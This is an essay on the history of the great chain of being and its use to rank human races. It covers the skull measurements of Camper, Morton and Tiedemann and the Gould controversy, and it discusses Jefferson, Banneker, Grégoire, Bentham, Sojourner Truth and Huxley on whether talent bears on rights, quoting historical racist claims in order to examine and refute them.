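Johnson also attacked the ladder itself. He argued that the highest created being is still infinitely far below an infinite God, and the lowest is infinitely far above nothing, so the ladder reaches neither end. There is also room for infinitely many more rungs between any two. He added that any reason to think God made every possible kind of being would also be a reason to think he made as many as possible of each kind, but there could obviously be more people than there are.

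Johnson's last objection concerns what the ranks do for each other. Jenyns had said that every rank probably helps to support the rest and that "no link in the chain can be broke". Johnson can't see what the ranks above and below gain from the one between them. As far as anyone can judge, a whole order of beings could vanish without inconvenience to its neighbours. This removes one reason for thinking that human misery is necessary, along with one reason for thinking that our disappearance would matter to other beings. Johnson didn't need the second reason, because he holds that evil must be felt by some conscious being before it is evil. A harm to humans is then bad because of what it does to humans, whatever its effect on the other ranks.

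In his *Philosophical Dictionary* (1764), Voltaire says that the idea of the chain delighted him at first, but that he stopped believing in it when he examined it. He points out that some species of plants and animals have died out, and that the English had already got rid of their wolves. He also sees an obvious gap between apes and humans, and finds it easy to imagine a two-legged animal filling it, one that couldn't speak but would understand our signs and serve us. People like the ladder, he suggests, because it resembles the Church hierarchy, with the pope at the top and the friars at the bottom. He objects that the comparison fails because a cardinal can become pope but no creature can become God.

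Extinction was the more damaging of Voltaire's two examples. A defender of the chain could say that the creature between apes and humans was living somewhere unexplored, but an extinct species shows that the world can continue without one of its kinds. This refutes the claim that every possible kind exists at every moment. Aquinas's argument is unaffected because it requires only a varied creation.

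### The ladder as a process in time

One way to save plenitude was to suppose that every possible kind will exist at some time, even if they never all exist together. Lovejoy called this change "temporalising" the chain. Oderberg says its supporters kept the idea of higher and lower grades but treated them as stages in an unfolding process. He finds elements of this outlook in Leibniz, Kant, and the French naturalists Buffon and Lamarck.

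Kant's 1755 book has a version that covers the whole universe. In it, worlds form out of scattered matter, and order spreads outwards as older worlds decay. Kant says we needn't mourn a world that perishes, because nature is rich enough to keep producing others. In his 1910 article *Kant and Evolution I*, Lovejoy credited Kant with anticipating the nebular hypothesis, the theory that the solar system condensed out of a cloud. But he warned that readers had misunderstood Kant's views on evolution by taking phrases out of context. A universe can develop without its species turning into other species.

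The Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet first ranked natural things on a fixed and very detailed ladder. Oderberg reports that it placed eels above water snakes, tube worms above moths, and stones above salts. In *La Palingénésie philosophique* (1769), Bonnet proposed that species would move up the ladder. He supposed that every animal carries an indestructible germ of a future body, and that after a future upheaval of the Earth all species would return in a more perfect form. Humans would move to a home better suited to their abilities and leave first place on this planet to the apes or the elephants. He thought there might then be a Newton among the apes and a great military engineer among the beavers.

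Nobody loses anything in Bonnet's scheme, because the same animals come back improved and humans have gone on to something better before the apes take over. But the older chain gave humans a permanent rank and made it the duty of each kind to keep to its place, while Bonnet let first place on Earth pass from humans to another species. A reader who accepted that succession but stopped believing in the indestructible germs, or in the better home elsewhere, would be left with one species giving way to another.

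Spreading the ranks over time also weakened the argument from variety. If all the ranks have to exist together, removing one makes the world poorer, but if each only has to exist at some point, a species that has already existed has made its contribution. German Romantic philosophers also made the later stages look better. Friedrich Schelling placed God within the process of becoming, so that perfection no longer came first. Once people expect the best to come last, they can easily take a newcomer's lateness as a sign of its superiority. That inference needs support, because a sequence can also get worse or change without direction.

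### Oderberg's hierarchy without the politics

Philosophers largely gave up the chain in the nineteenth century, and Oderberg says it has not returned since. He thinks they gave up too much. He sets aside the strong forms of plenitude and continuity, builds on gradation, and defines exactly what it means for one kind of being to be superior to another.

The basic idea, from Aristotle, is that the superior kind can do what the inferior kind can do, and more. Oderberg restricts this to "generic" powers, meaning very general ones that belong to a thing's nature. Kind A is superior to kind B if A has all of B's generic powers and at least one other, and if B's powers don't wholly explain the extra ones. This puts plants, animals and humans in the same order as Aristotle's powers of soul did. Photosynthesis doesn't lift plants above animals, because it is just one way of feeding. Bats can fly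 and dolphins can't, but Oderberg thinks the general features of mammals explain flight, so neither outranks the other.

Ranking angels above humans requires a second clause, because angels have no bodies and so lack many human powers. This clause allows a kind to be superior even when it shares only some of the lower kind's powers, provided that nothing in the lower kind explains the superior kind's other features. Angels share intellect and will with humans, but they are immaterial and know things without reasoning step by step. Humans have digestion and eyesight, which angels lack, but beasts have these powers too, so they don't raise humans above angels.

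The definition is careful, but it is made to fit a ranking that Oderberg already accepts. He lists the superiority of angels over humans among the results that any definition must deliver. He says that the right level of generality and the possibility of a complete ranking "come as a package", so the powers count as generic partly because they produce a ranking. With a more detailed list of powers, bats and dolphins would each have an advantage, and neither would rank higher overall. Oderberg also assumes that processes without awareness can't wholly explain awareness, and that awareness can't wholly explain reason. A biologist who rejects these assumptions would find no ranks at all, and Oderberg says that he isn't writing for such readers.

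Even readers who accept the whole hierarchy learn little from it about how one being may treat another. Oderberg deliberately leaves the hierarchy's implications aside. He criticises eighteenth-century writers for using the chain to keep people in their stations, as Pope did when he wrote that some must be "greater than the rest". He thinks they confused the nature of a role with the nature of the person who fills it. The role of monarch has its own nature, but the person who holds it has the same nature as a serf. He allows that some social hierarchies may still be justified, but considers that a question for ethics and politics.

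His ranking also applies to kinds, and individuals have a place in it only as members of a kind. A kind's rank depends on which generic powers it has, not on how well any member uses them. Someone who loses a normal human power through illness or injury therefore stays on the human rung, and Newton stands on the same rung as the slowest pupil in his school. A mind that could do a year of Newton's reasoning in a second would stand there too, unless it also had some further power that ours can't explain.

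## Human races placed on the chain, and the measurement of skulls

A hierarchy of kinds gives all humans the same rank if humanity is a single kind. Eighteenth-century writers who wanted to rank Europeans above Africans therefore had to claim either that the world's peoples were several kinds or that there were ranks within humanity. Either way, they needed some sign of each people's rank, and towards the end of the century many of them looked for it in the skull.

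Medieval theologians had also ranked people, but by qualities a person could gain or lose. According to Ogunnaike's *From Heathen to Sub-Human* (2016), Aquinas distinguished between all people, the just and the blessed by how fully they knew and loved God, so a shepherd could outrank a king. Ogunnaike argues that modern racism, which ranks peoples by a fixed inherited nature, could arise only once this religious view had declined. That may be true of racist theory, but Spain conquered Mexico and Peru, and the Atlantic slave trade began, while the religious view was still dominant.

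### The gap between apes and people

Anyone who believed in continuity, the principle that the chain had no gaps, had to find something between apes and humans. Many writers filled the gap with people they already knew about. *The Hierarchy of Humanity* (2021) describes how they depicted non-European races as stages between the apes and the highest human type. Continuity didn't require this, since the missing creature could have been an undiscovered animal.

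Carl Linnaeus, the Swedish naturalist who founded the modern system of naming species, sorted living things into nested groups rather than on a ladder. Species sat inside genera and genera inside orders, and groups at the same level had equal rank. But in the tenth edition of his *System of Nature* (1758), he divided humans into four geographical varieties and gave each a character as well as a colour. Marks's encyclopedia entry *Great Chain of Being* quotes him describing Europeans as "very smart, creative" and "governed by law", and Africans as "sluggish, lazy" and "governed by whim". He listed Native Americans first, so the order of the list was probably not a ranking, but he certainly ranked the varieties through the adjectives he chose. He offered no measurements to support these descriptions, and wrote about laws and laziness as if they were bodily traits like hair.

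His French rival, the Count de Buffon, thought that nature ran from lower forms to higher ones but considered the differences between peoples superficial. He wrote in 1766 that humans were all the same, "whether varnished black in the tropics" or shrunken by polar cold. Someone could therefore rank species without ranking races, or give up ranking species and still rank races.

Both men were monogenists, who held that all humans share a single origin, as the story of Adam and Eve implies. Polygenists held that the races had separate origins, and usually that they were separate species. According to a remark by Lovejoy that Ogunnaike quotes, a difference of kind on the chain always counted as a difference of excellence, so a writer who made Africans a separate species also gave them a separate rank. Abolitionists often cited the Bible in reply, but a shared ancestor doesn't settle how people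 should treat each other. John Bachman, a Lutheran pastor in South Carolina, published a long defence of common descent in 1850 and also defended slavery.

Edward Long, a planter and judge who had lived in Jamaica for about twelve years, used polygenism to defend slavery in his *History of Jamaica* (1774). He described Africans as a different species of the same genus as Europeans, and set out a series that rose from the orangutan through the Khoikhoi and the peoples of West Africa to white people. He made the gap between orangutans and Africans seem small by denying that Africans had any arts or sciences and by crediting orangutans, on the basis of travellers' tales, with nearly human understanding. He thought orangutans might learn to do household work. He also claimed that people of mixed descent were mostly infertile with each other, like mules, which anyone living on a Jamaican estate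 could have seen was false.

Francis Williams, a free black Jamaican who had run a school and written Latin verse, was especially awkward for Long. Long printed one of Williams's odes with a translation, then spent pages finding fault with it. Long's claim was about what a whole species could do, so a single exception was enough to refute it, even though one good poet proves little about the average ability of a people.

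### Camper's angle and White's gradation

Petrus Camper, a Dutch anatomist and skilled draughtsman, wanted to help artists, who kept giving black figures European faces. He drew a skull in profile and ruled two lines across it, one from the opening of the ear to the base of the nose and the other from the forehead to the front of the upper jaw. The angle between them is the facial angle. It is small if the jaw juts forward and close to 90 degrees if the face is nearly vertical.

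In a book published in 1791, two years after his death, Camper gave facial angles of about 42 degrees for a tailed monkey, 58 for an orangutan, 70 for an African and for a Kalmyk (a people of Mongol origin), and 80 for a European. He said Roman sculptors had used 95 and Greek sculptors 100. The highest angles on his scale therefore come from statues, and no ordinary living person has a Greek statue's profile. The angle also depends as much on the jaw as on the forehead, and it is larger in small children than in their parents, so it is a poor measure of reasoning.

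The series made Africans look almost as close to orangutans as to Europeans, because their facial angle differed from the orangutan's by 12 degrees and from the European's by 10. But Camper's orangutan was young, and an ape's jaws grow forward as it matures. In 1835 the English anatomist Richard Owen reported angles of only about 30 to 35 degrees for adult orangutans and chimpanzees, which put apes much further from humans than Camper's series had suggested.

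Camper believed in common descent, and told an audience in 1764 that it made no difference whether Adam was black or white. Polygenists adopted his facial angle anyway. The French naturalist Julien-Joseph Virey used it to divide humanity into two species. The 1824 edition of his natural history of humankind includes an illustration, which Marks reproduces, of an African head placed between a European's and an ape's.

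Charles White, a Manchester surgeon, tried to prove the whole series in his *Account of the Regular Gradation in Man* (1799), which uses Camper's angle and adds many comparisons of his own, such as the length of the forearm. He concluded that wherever Africans differ from Europeans, the difference brings them nearer to the ape. His method guaranteed this result. He thought that Africans had better memories and sharper senses than Europeans, but he decided that animals excel in these too and counted them as further signs of a lower place. Apes have thin lips and straight body hair, as Europeans often do, so a surgeon who began with those traits could have placed Europeans nearer to the ape.

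White nevertheless opposed slavery. He said that many Africans were at least the equals of thousands of Europeans in ability, and that the law shouldn't give a Newton or a Shakespeare more freedom than people of lesser capacities. He ranked whole peoples more confidently than his evidence allowed, but denied that a higher rank gave anyone the right to own a person of a lower one. Long and White agreed about separate origins and roughly about the order of the races, so neither belief can explain why Long defended slavery and White opposed it.

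### Morton's skulls

Samuel George Morton, a Philadelphia physician, collected nearly a thousand human skulls before he died in 1851. Some came from ancient burial sites or recent cemeteries, and correspondents around the world sent him others. He wanted to know the volume of each braincase as an estimate of brain size. For *Crania Americana* (1839), he and an assistant filled 256 skulls, more than half of them Native American, with white pepper seed and then measured the volume of the seed.

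Seed is light, uneven in size and easy to compress, so the same skull could give different results on different days. In 1841 Morton began measuring again with lead shot. He had also found mistakes in his assistant's work, and from then on he took the measurements himself.

When Morton measured skulls with seed, he reported a mean capacity of 87 cubic inches for "Caucasians" and 78 for "Ethiopians", his name for Africans, who ranked last. In his 1849 catalogue he used shot, and Native Americans ranked last instead. *The Mismeasure of Science* (Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues, 2011) gives the means in that catalogue as 92 for Caucasians, 85 for Malays, 83 for Africans and 79 for Native Americans.

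The figure of 92 is the mean for what Morton called the "Teutonic Family" of Germans, English and Anglo-Americans, not for Caucasians as a whole. *Gould on Morton, Redux* (Kaplan, Pigliucci and Banta, 2015) quotes his explanation that he took no average for the whole race because his collection had so many Hindu and Egyptian skulls. He didn't take the same precaution with Native Americans, whose overall mean included the small skulls of Peruvians. Even if each number is correct, the comparison is unfair because it sets the largest-headed branch of one race against the average of another.

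Historians disagree about what Morton wanted to show. Lewis and colleagues doubt that he equated skull capacity with intelligence. Others think he cared mainly about whether the races had separate origins, and one scholar considers the table of capacities in *Crania Americana* little more than an afterthought. Mitchell (2018), in *The fault in his seeds*, notes that Morton's opinions of different peoples' minds followed much the same order as their skull capacities in his figures. Morton also ranked people within the Caucasian race. He described the English as unsurpassed in intellect, while the "wild look and manner" of people in south-west Ireland reminded him of a barbarous age.

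Morton certainly used skulls to argue that the races had separate origins. In *Crania Aegyptiaca* (1844) he claimed that racial differences, including differences in skull size, had not changed since the time of the pharaohs. On the last page he added that black people had held the same social position then as in his own day, "that of servants and slaves". This claim didn't depend on skull measurements, and even if true, it would not show that slavery was right in either period. But Morton sent his books to John C. Calhoun, a leading defender of slavery in American politics, who welcomed them as support.

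### Tiedemann's opposite conclusion

Friedrich Tiedemann, an anatomist at Heidelberg, had published a similar study in the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society in 1836. He filled 248 skulls with millet seed and weighed the seed. He concluded that "neither anatomy nor physiology can justify our placing [black people] beneath the Europeans" in either morals or intellect.

Tiedemann never calculated an average for each race. Mitchell did so from Tiedemann's published measurements, which makes it possible to compare the two men's results.

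| Group, in Morton's terms | Morton's skulls, 1839 | Mean capacity (cubic inches of seed) | Tiedemann's skulls, 1836 | Mean (ounces of seed) | Smallest to largest (ounces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 52 | 87 | 117 | 39.6 | 27.8 to 57.5 |
| Mongolian | 10 | 83 | 20 | 38.4 | 25.0 to 49.2 |
| Malay | 18 | 81 | 43 | 38.6 | 19.4 to 49.2 |
| American | 147 | 80 | 27 | 39.2 | 31.8 to 59.0 |
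| Ethiopian | 29 | 78 | 41 | 37.2 | 25.0 to 54.3 |

Caucasians come first and Africans last in both sets of means. Morton saw a hierarchy in these averages, while Tiedemann focused on the ranges and saw that every group had both small and large skulls. The largest African skull in his collection held almost 15 ounces more than the average European one, and the largest of all was Native American. Mitchell points out that neither man explained why he had chosen his statistic.

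Tiedemann's reasoning has a weakness too, because wide ranges alone don't prove that groups are equal. Two groups can overlap a great deal and still have different averages, as men and women do in height. The ranges do show that race is a very bad guide to the size of any particular person's skull. The averages were also too unstable to support a ranking. Native Americans are second in Tiedemann's data, but fourth in Morton's measurements with seed and last in Morton's measurements with shot. When Tiedemann expanded his data to 489 skulls in 1837, Malays fell just below Africans.

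Both men also had political views. Tiedemann condemned the slave trade at the end of his tables and praised Britain for abolishing slavery in its colonies. He also believed that brain size and intellect were closely connected, so he accepted brain size as a measure of intellect and disputed only the result. In 1838 a phrenologist, who claimed to read character from the shape of the head, attacked Tiedemann by calculating the averages he had left out. The Haitian anthropologist Anténor Firmin sided with Tiedemann in 1885 and predicted that future evidence would prove him right.

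### The dispute over Morton's honesty

Few people were reading Morton by 1978, when the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Science* that racial prejudice had distorted his results. Gould repeated the charge in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), a bestseller about the belief that inborn differences explain why some groups stand above others in society. Jacobin's *Remeasuring Stephen Jay Gould* (2017) says the error Gould found in skull measurement and later IQ testing was to reduce intelligence to one number and rank people by it. This criticism of the scale claim would hold even if Morton had measured every skull perfectly, whereas the charge of prejudice concerned where he had placed people on the scale.

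Gould accepted the shot measurements as accurate and compared them with the earlier seed measurements. He estimated that the mean had risen by 5.4 cubic inches for Africans, 2.2 for Native Americans and only 1.8 for Caucasians. If the seed had simply settled badly, all the means should have risen by about the same amount. He suggested that Morton had unknowingly shaken and pressed more seed into Caucasian skulls and filled African ones lightly. He didn't accuse Morton of fraud, and he praised him for publishing so much of his data.

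In 2011 Lewis and colleagues reported that they had measured 308 of the 670 skulls for which Morton published capacities. They found clear errors in Morton's figures for only seven. The three skulls he had overestimated most belonged to an Egyptian whom he classed as "Negro", a Seminole and an African, the reverse of what prejudice would predict. They also found mistakes by Gould. He had said that Morton never worked out averages for particular Native American peoples, but Morton had done so at least twelve times in *Crania Americana*. In Gould's own recalculation, the races hardly differed. But he gave Caucasians 85 cubic inches when the figure should have been 87, and he left out many Native American skulls by a rule he applied to no other group.

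*Morton, Gould, and Bias* (Weisberg and Paul, 2016) explains why the new measurements couldn't clear Morton, although newspapers reported that they had. The team had checked his shot figures, which Gould had never doubted. Gould's evidence was the difference between the shot and seed figures. Weisberg's earlier article, *Remeasuring man* (2014), found most of Gould's arguments sound, though overstated in places. According to Weisberg's poster summarising that article, Gould's errors included the claims that skulls of different races don't differ at all and that Native Americans had the largest skulls in the collection.

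Lewis and colleagues also replied that measurements with seed are erratic. Among the Native American skulls that Morton measured both ways, one came out 12 cubic inches larger the second time and another 10 smaller. Kaplan and colleagues tested whether such errors could account for Gould's result. Gould had identified 18 African skulls that Morton remeasured, so the team drew random sets of 18 skulls from the Native American measurements and calculated how much each set's mean had changed. The mean rose by more than 5 cubic inches in far fewer than one per cent of the sets. Random error alone was therefore very unlikely to explain the African figure.

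The test, however, depended on the African skulls of 1839 and 1849 being comparable, and Gould was partly comparing different skulls. Morton had borrowed many skulls for his earlier book and never measured them again. By Gould's own reconstruction, 11 of the 29 African skulls and about 30 of the roughly 50 Caucasian ones were missing from the later figures.

Mitchell then found seed measurements that nobody had used before. Morton had written them beside at least 51 of the skulls in his own copy of his 1840 catalogue. Many of these skulls also have shot measurements, so the two methods can be compared on the same skull.

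| Group | Rise from seed to shot, Gould's estimate | Rise in skulls Morton measured both ways | Number of those skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 5.4 | 1.9 | 5 |
| Native American | 2.2 | 2.2 | 111 |
| Caucasian | 1.8 | 3.4 | 22 |

The rises are in cubic inches. If Morton had packed extra seed into Caucasian skulls, they should have gained least when he changed to shot, but they gained more than the African ones. Five African skulls are too few to prove that he treated all 29 fairly, and Mitchell allows that Gould could still be right about the missing ones, though there is no longer much reason to think so. The borrowed skulls explain Gould's figures better than the idea that prejudice affected how Morton packed the seed.

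### From a skull to a mind

Mitchell concludes that Morton's bias was in how he interpreted the numbers, not in the measurements he made with seed. Skull capacity depends partly on body size, and Morton had no record of how tall or heavy most of these people had been. Scientific American's *Defending Stephen Jay Gould's Crusade against Biological Determinism* adds that neither Morton nor the 2011 team corrected for age, sex or stature. Correcting for sex is difficult. Weisberg reports that Morton's African males had larger skulls on average than his Caucasian males, but Lewis and colleagues object that Morton had probably judged sex largely by size.

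Brain size is weakly related to mental ability. In brain scans of living people, it has a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 with intelligence test scores, which leaves more than nine-tenths of the variation in scores unexplained. A weak correlation among individuals can't show that two groups differ in ability, or why they differ. For example, men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's on average, but the two sexes get about the same average scores on intelligence tests.

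The collection couldn't have represented the world's peoples anyway. Kaplan and colleagues point out that Morton relied heavily on whatever skulls people sent him, often from populations that war and disease had destroyed or scattered, and that he put Indigenous Australians and Africans in one race. They think Gould was wrong to look for a better average in such material, because there was no correct one to find. In their own analysis, differences between individual skulls account for 44 times as much of the variation as differences between Morton's races.

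The skulls are still useful for some purposes. Asher (2024), in *Could 19th-Century Authors Have Noticed Bergmann's "Rule" in Humans?*, ignored race and grouped Morton's and Tiedemann's skulls by latitude. In both collections, skull capacity increases with distance north of the equator, probably in part because large, round bodies and heads lose heat more slowly. In Morton's data, 14 of the 17 places beyond 45 degrees of latitude are in the upper half for skull size, compared with 36 of the 77 places nearer the equator. The pattern doesn't hold in the southern hemisphere, where Morton had few skulls from high latitudes. Morton knew where most of his skulls came from and could have tried the same comparison. The German biologist Carl Bergmann described the pattern in animals in 1847, two years before Morton published his last catalogue.

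## Jefferson, Grégoire and Huxley on talent and rights

Charles White ranked Africans below Europeans but opposed slavery, and some better-known men took similar positions. Thomas Jefferson, who drafted the Declaration of Independence and lived off the labour of enslaved people, suspected that Black people were inferior in reason but wrote that this had no bearing on their rights. The English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley was much surer of the ranking than Jefferson, but like White he wanted slavery abolished.

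### Jefferson's suspicion

Jefferson set out his doubts in *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785), in a chapter about the state's laws, while explaining a plan for gradual emancipation that the legislature never adopted. Children born into slavery after the law passed would stay with their parents for some years, then learn farming, a craft or a science at public expense. When the women reached eighteen and the men twenty-one, the state would give them weapons, tools and farm animals and send them away to found a colony. It would bring in an equal number of white settlers to replace them.

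Jefferson expected readers to ask why the freed people couldn't stay. He first gave a political reason, that white prejudice and Black people's "ten thousand recollections" of what they had suffered would probably end in one race exterminating the other. He then added supposed differences of body and mind. He judged Black people equal to white people in memory, much inferior in reason and dull in imagination, and thought that scarcely one could follow Euclid's geometry. He called the poems of Phillis Wheatley, who had published a collection in London while still enslaved, "below the dignity of criticism". He ranked Ignatius Sancho, a London shopkeeper known for his letters, first among Black authors but last among comparable white ones, and wondered whether somebody else had improved the letters.

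Jefferson knew that slavery itself might explain a lack of learning. But he argued that Roman slaves had lived in worse conditions and still included the philosopher Epictetus and the playwright Terence, who were white, so the difference must come from nature. He did not extend this conclusion to morals. He blamed theft by enslaved people on their situation, reasoning that a man whom no property law protects has little reason to respect such laws. He believed that nature had treated Black people fairly in "the heart", whether or not it had done so in intellect.

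Further on, Jefferson became more cautious. He wrote that nobody can dissect reason or dissolve it in a flask, and that a mistaken conclusion would "degrade a whole race of men" from the place on the scale of beings that God may have given them. He therefore offered Black inferiority as "a suspicion only". But he was quite firm about policy. He went straight on to call the difference of colour, "and perhaps of faculty", a powerful obstacle to emancipation, and to insist that anyone freed must go "beyond the reach of mixture".

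### Banneker's almanac

On August 19, 1791, Benjamin Banneker, a free Black farmer in Maryland who had largely taught himself astronomy, wrote to Jefferson, then secretary of state. He enclosed an almanac he had calculated for the following year, in manuscript so that Jefferson could see it in Banneker's own handwriting. An almanac-maker has to work out where the sun and moon will be throughout the year, so the almanac was evidence against Jefferson's earlier doubts about whether Black people could follow Euclid.

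Banneker mentions the almanac only near the end of the letter, and says he hadn't originally planned to write the rest. He begins by claiming that God gave all people the same sensations and faculties, then quotes the Declaration of Independence to Jefferson, who had drafted it. He writes that Jefferson had denounced Britain for trying to reduce Americans to slavery, and was now guilty of "that most criminal act, which you professedly detested in others". This accusation doesn't depend on the almanac or on Banneker's mathematical ability.

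Jefferson replied to Banneker eleven days later, on August 30, 1791. He wrote that nobody wished more than he did to see "such proofs as you exhibit", and that he hoped to see Black people's condition improve as fast as circumstances allowed. He did not mention the accusation. The same day, he sent the almanac to the Marquis de Condorcet, secretary of the Academy of Sciences in Paris. He described Banneker to Condorcet as "a very respectable Mathematician" and reported that he had seen "very elegant solutions of Geometrical problems by him". He hoped that more such cases would show that the apparent lack of talent among Black people was due entirely to their bad conditions.

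A Philadelphia printer sold Banneker's letter and Jefferson's reply as a pamphlet in 1792, according to the National Park Service's *The Letters of Benjamin Banneker & Thomas Jefferson*.

### Grégoire's book and the Newton letter

Henri Grégoire, a Catholic bishop who had sat in the French revolutionary assemblies, collected many more cases in *De la littérature des nègres* (1808), which Project Gutenberg reprints in French. According to Monticello's catalogue of Jefferson's library, the dedication names Jefferson among those who had pleaded the cause of Black people. Grégoire also spent several pages refuting Jefferson.

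Grégoire wrote that Jefferson needed to show that Black people could never rival white people placed in the same circumstances, and that disparaging two Black writers did not show this. He argued that Jefferson assumed the point in dispute by answering that the gifted Roman slaves were white. Grégoire borrowed Jefferson's defence of his countrymen. A French author, the abbé Raynal, had complained that America hadn't yet produced any famous men, and Jefferson had asked him to wait until Americans had been a nation for as long as the Greeks had before Homer. Grégoire asked for the same patience on behalf of Africans. He observed that the only defenders of white superiority were white, which made them judges in their own case, and recalled the fable of a lion who sees a painting of a man overpowering a lion and remarks that lions have no painters.

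At the end of his first chapter, Grégoire argues that Black people have the same nature as white people and therefore the same rights and duties, which come before any development of their abilities. This argument doesn't depend on examples of gifted Black writers. He asks whether anyone would want to distribute society's advantages by a scale of virtues and talents, since many white people would find no place on it.

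Jefferson thanked Grégoire on 25 February 1809, a week before leaving the presidency. In the passage Monticello prints as *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire*, he says that his doubts came from what he had seen in Virginia, where Black people had little chance to develop or use their abilities. He hopes to see those doubts completely refuted, but adds that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". Isaac Newton, he writes, surpassed other people in understanding but was "not therefore Lord of the person or property of others".

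White had used Newton in much the same way ten years earlier. The example turns the slaveholder's premise against him. If a better mind gave one man the right to own another, a planter's more intelligent neighbour would have the right to own him, which few planters would have accepted.

Jefferson ended his *Letter to Henri Gregoire* (text at Teaching American History) by thanking Grégoire for "many instances" of "respectable intelligence". He was less polite about these examples in a letter to the poet and diplomat Joel Barlow on October 8, 1809. He complained that Grégoire's "credulity" had led him to gather every story he could find, however weak the authority, without separating Black people from people of mixed descent. He called his reply to the bishop "a very soft answer".

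Jefferson had also lowered his opinion of Banneker, who had died three years earlier. He said that Banneker knew enough spherical trigonometry to make almanacs, but perhaps had help from a neighbour called Ellicott, and that his long letter showed "a mind of very common stature". Jefferson denied ever holding a fixed opinion. He expected Saint-Domingue, where formerly enslaved people had founded the state of Haiti in 1804, to provide evidence on the question in time.

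### What each reply risks

Banneker's almanac and Grégoire's biographies are evidence against the placement claim, and they were good evidence against what Jefferson had written, because he had come close to saying that no Black person could do geometry. But examples persuade only readers who accept them, and Jefferson found a reason to discount each one. He said Wheatley was no poet, and suggested that Sancho might have had an editor and Banneker might have had help from Ellicott. In the *Notes* he had also claimed that people of mixed descent were visibly improved in mind, and treated this as proof that Black inferiority was natural. He could therefore count any achievement by a person of mixed descent as support for his suspicion.

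Grégoire had encountered the same trick from Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology. When people pointed to talented Black people, Gall replied that their skulls must be closer in shape to white people's. He also supposed that stupid white people had skulls closer to Black people's, so no example could count against his theory.

Examples of talent also do little to help people who have no talent to show. If Banneker deserved freedom because he could calculate eclipses, a man who couldn't add could be kept in slavery. Neither Banneker nor Grégoire believed this, and both avoided the implication by also arguing from rights.

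Under the Newton argument, the man who can't add keeps his rights even if Jefferson's suspicion were correct. But the argument doesn't refute that suspicion. Someone can agree that talent gives no one the right to own another person and still keep Black people out of schools and public office on the ground that those should go to the able. A false ranking can do a lot of harm even without slavery, so someone still has to refute it, as Grégoire tried to do.

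The argument also needs a basis for rights other than talent, and the letter doesn't give one. Newton and his neighbours could all run their own lives, so the comparison counts against the view that rights increase with intelligence. But Aristotle could have accepted it, because he held that natural slaves can't deliberate and so fall below the threshold for running their own lives. Jefferson believed that Black people had as good a moral sense as anyone, and he could have made moral sense the qualification for rights, but he didn't say so to Grégoire.

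### The principle at Monticello

Jefferson enslaved more than six hundred people over his lifetime. He freed two while he was alive and five in his will. He died deeply in debt in 1826, and his family auctioned most of the people he still enslaved at his death.

Jefferson may well have believed what he wrote about Newton. He called slavery unjust for most of his life, and he didn't claim that Black people's supposed inferiority gave him a right to own them. The principle ruled out that defence, but for the rest of his life he could still argue for waiting, on the grounds that emancipation might start a race war or that the people he would be freeing weren't ready. In 1814 Edward Coles, a young Virginian who had inherited slaves, asked him to lead a campaign for emancipation. Jefferson replied that this was work for the young and urged Coles to stay in Virginia and look after the people he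 owned, but Coles later took them to Illinois and freed them.

The ranking also still influenced Jefferson's plan for what would happen after emancipation. Under the plan in the *Notes*, Virginia would have sent freed Black people away and replaced them with white settlers. Jefferson wanted to declare the exiles "a free and independant people", but he gave them no choice about going. By sending a woman of eighteen away from the only place she had ever lived, the state would have acted as lord of her person even as it declared her free, and it is hard to see how Virginia had that right if Newton had no such right over his neighbours.

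### Bentham's footnote

In a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham went further than Jefferson by asking about beings whose reason really is slight. He thinks the question to ask is "Can they suffer?" The French, he says, have already discovered that black skin is no reason to abandon a human being to a tormentor, and people may one day see that the number of an animal's legs is no better reason. He also rejects reason and speech as dividing lines, because a full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby.

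Infants and animals pass this test, and no one has to prove any talent to pass it. But it secures less than Jefferson's principle does. In the same footnote Bentham allows people to kill animals for food, because animals don't dread the future and usually meet a quicker death from us than they would in the wild. What he rules out is tormenting them. A slaveholder who prided himself on his kindness could claim to meet that standard, though he couldn't meet Jefferson's. (Bentham opposed slavery too, but he needed more than the footnote to do it.)

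### Sojourner Truth's pint

Women's rights campaigners faced the same choice between disputing a ranking and denying that it mattered. Sojourner Truth, who had escaped from slavery in New York, addressed a convention in Akron, Ohio, on 29 May 1851. Marius Robinson, a secretary of the convention, printed her speech three weeks later in the newspaper he edited. In his version, which Feminists for Liberty reprints in *Ain't I A Woman?*, she supposes that a woman has a pint of intellect and a man a quart, and asks why the woman can't "have her little pint full". Without agreeing that women have half the intellect of men, she argues that this would be no reason to give them less than they can hold.

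Balkansky (2021) explains in *Sojourner Truth's Most Famous Speech* that Truth's exact words are uncertain. Robinson's version ends with the white man caught between the slave and the woman as if "between a hawk and a buzzard", while another account from the same summer ends with women and slaves looking to men for protection. The famous version, with the refrain "ar'n't I a woman?", comes from Frances Gage, who had presided over the convention but didn't publish her account until 1863. Gage wrote it in an imitation of southern slave dialect, though Truth had never lived in the South and spoke only Dutch until she was nine. Truth's biographer Nell Irvin Painter concluded that nobody can recover the speech exactly, but that Robinson's version is more reliable. Robinson may also have gone over his text with Truth before printing it.

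In Gage's version, Truth asks what intellect has to do with the rights of women or Black people, which is very close to Jefferson's point to Grégoire. In Robinson's, she tells the men not to fear that women will take too many rights, because women can't take more than their pint will hold. She may be joking at the men's expense, but taken literally, the remark means that women's capacity limits how much of their rights they can use. Gage's version states the bolder principle but is the less trustworthy text, so it isn't safe to credit Truth with that principle.

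### Huxley's fair field

Huxley wrote *Emancipation–Black and White* (Huxley, 1865) at the end of the American Civil War. In it he says that no rational person who knows the facts believes the average Black man is the equal of the average white man. He expects white people, who he says have bigger brains and smaller jaws, to win any contest "carried on by thoughts and not by bites". He cites no measurements. He could be more careful about anatomy. *Professor Huxley on the Negro Question*, a pamphlet about his views, dismisses the supposedly longer heel and flatter foot of Black people as hypothetical.

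Huxley still thought abolition was right. He appealed to a moral law that nobody can arbitrarily dominate another person without grievous damage to his own nature, and not to equal natural rights, which he said might be "an illogical delusion". On this view, the master gains more from abolition than the slave does. This is an odd argument to emphasize, because it condemns slavery for what it does to the slaveholder. A slaveholder who felt undamaged would need a reason that concerned the person he owned.

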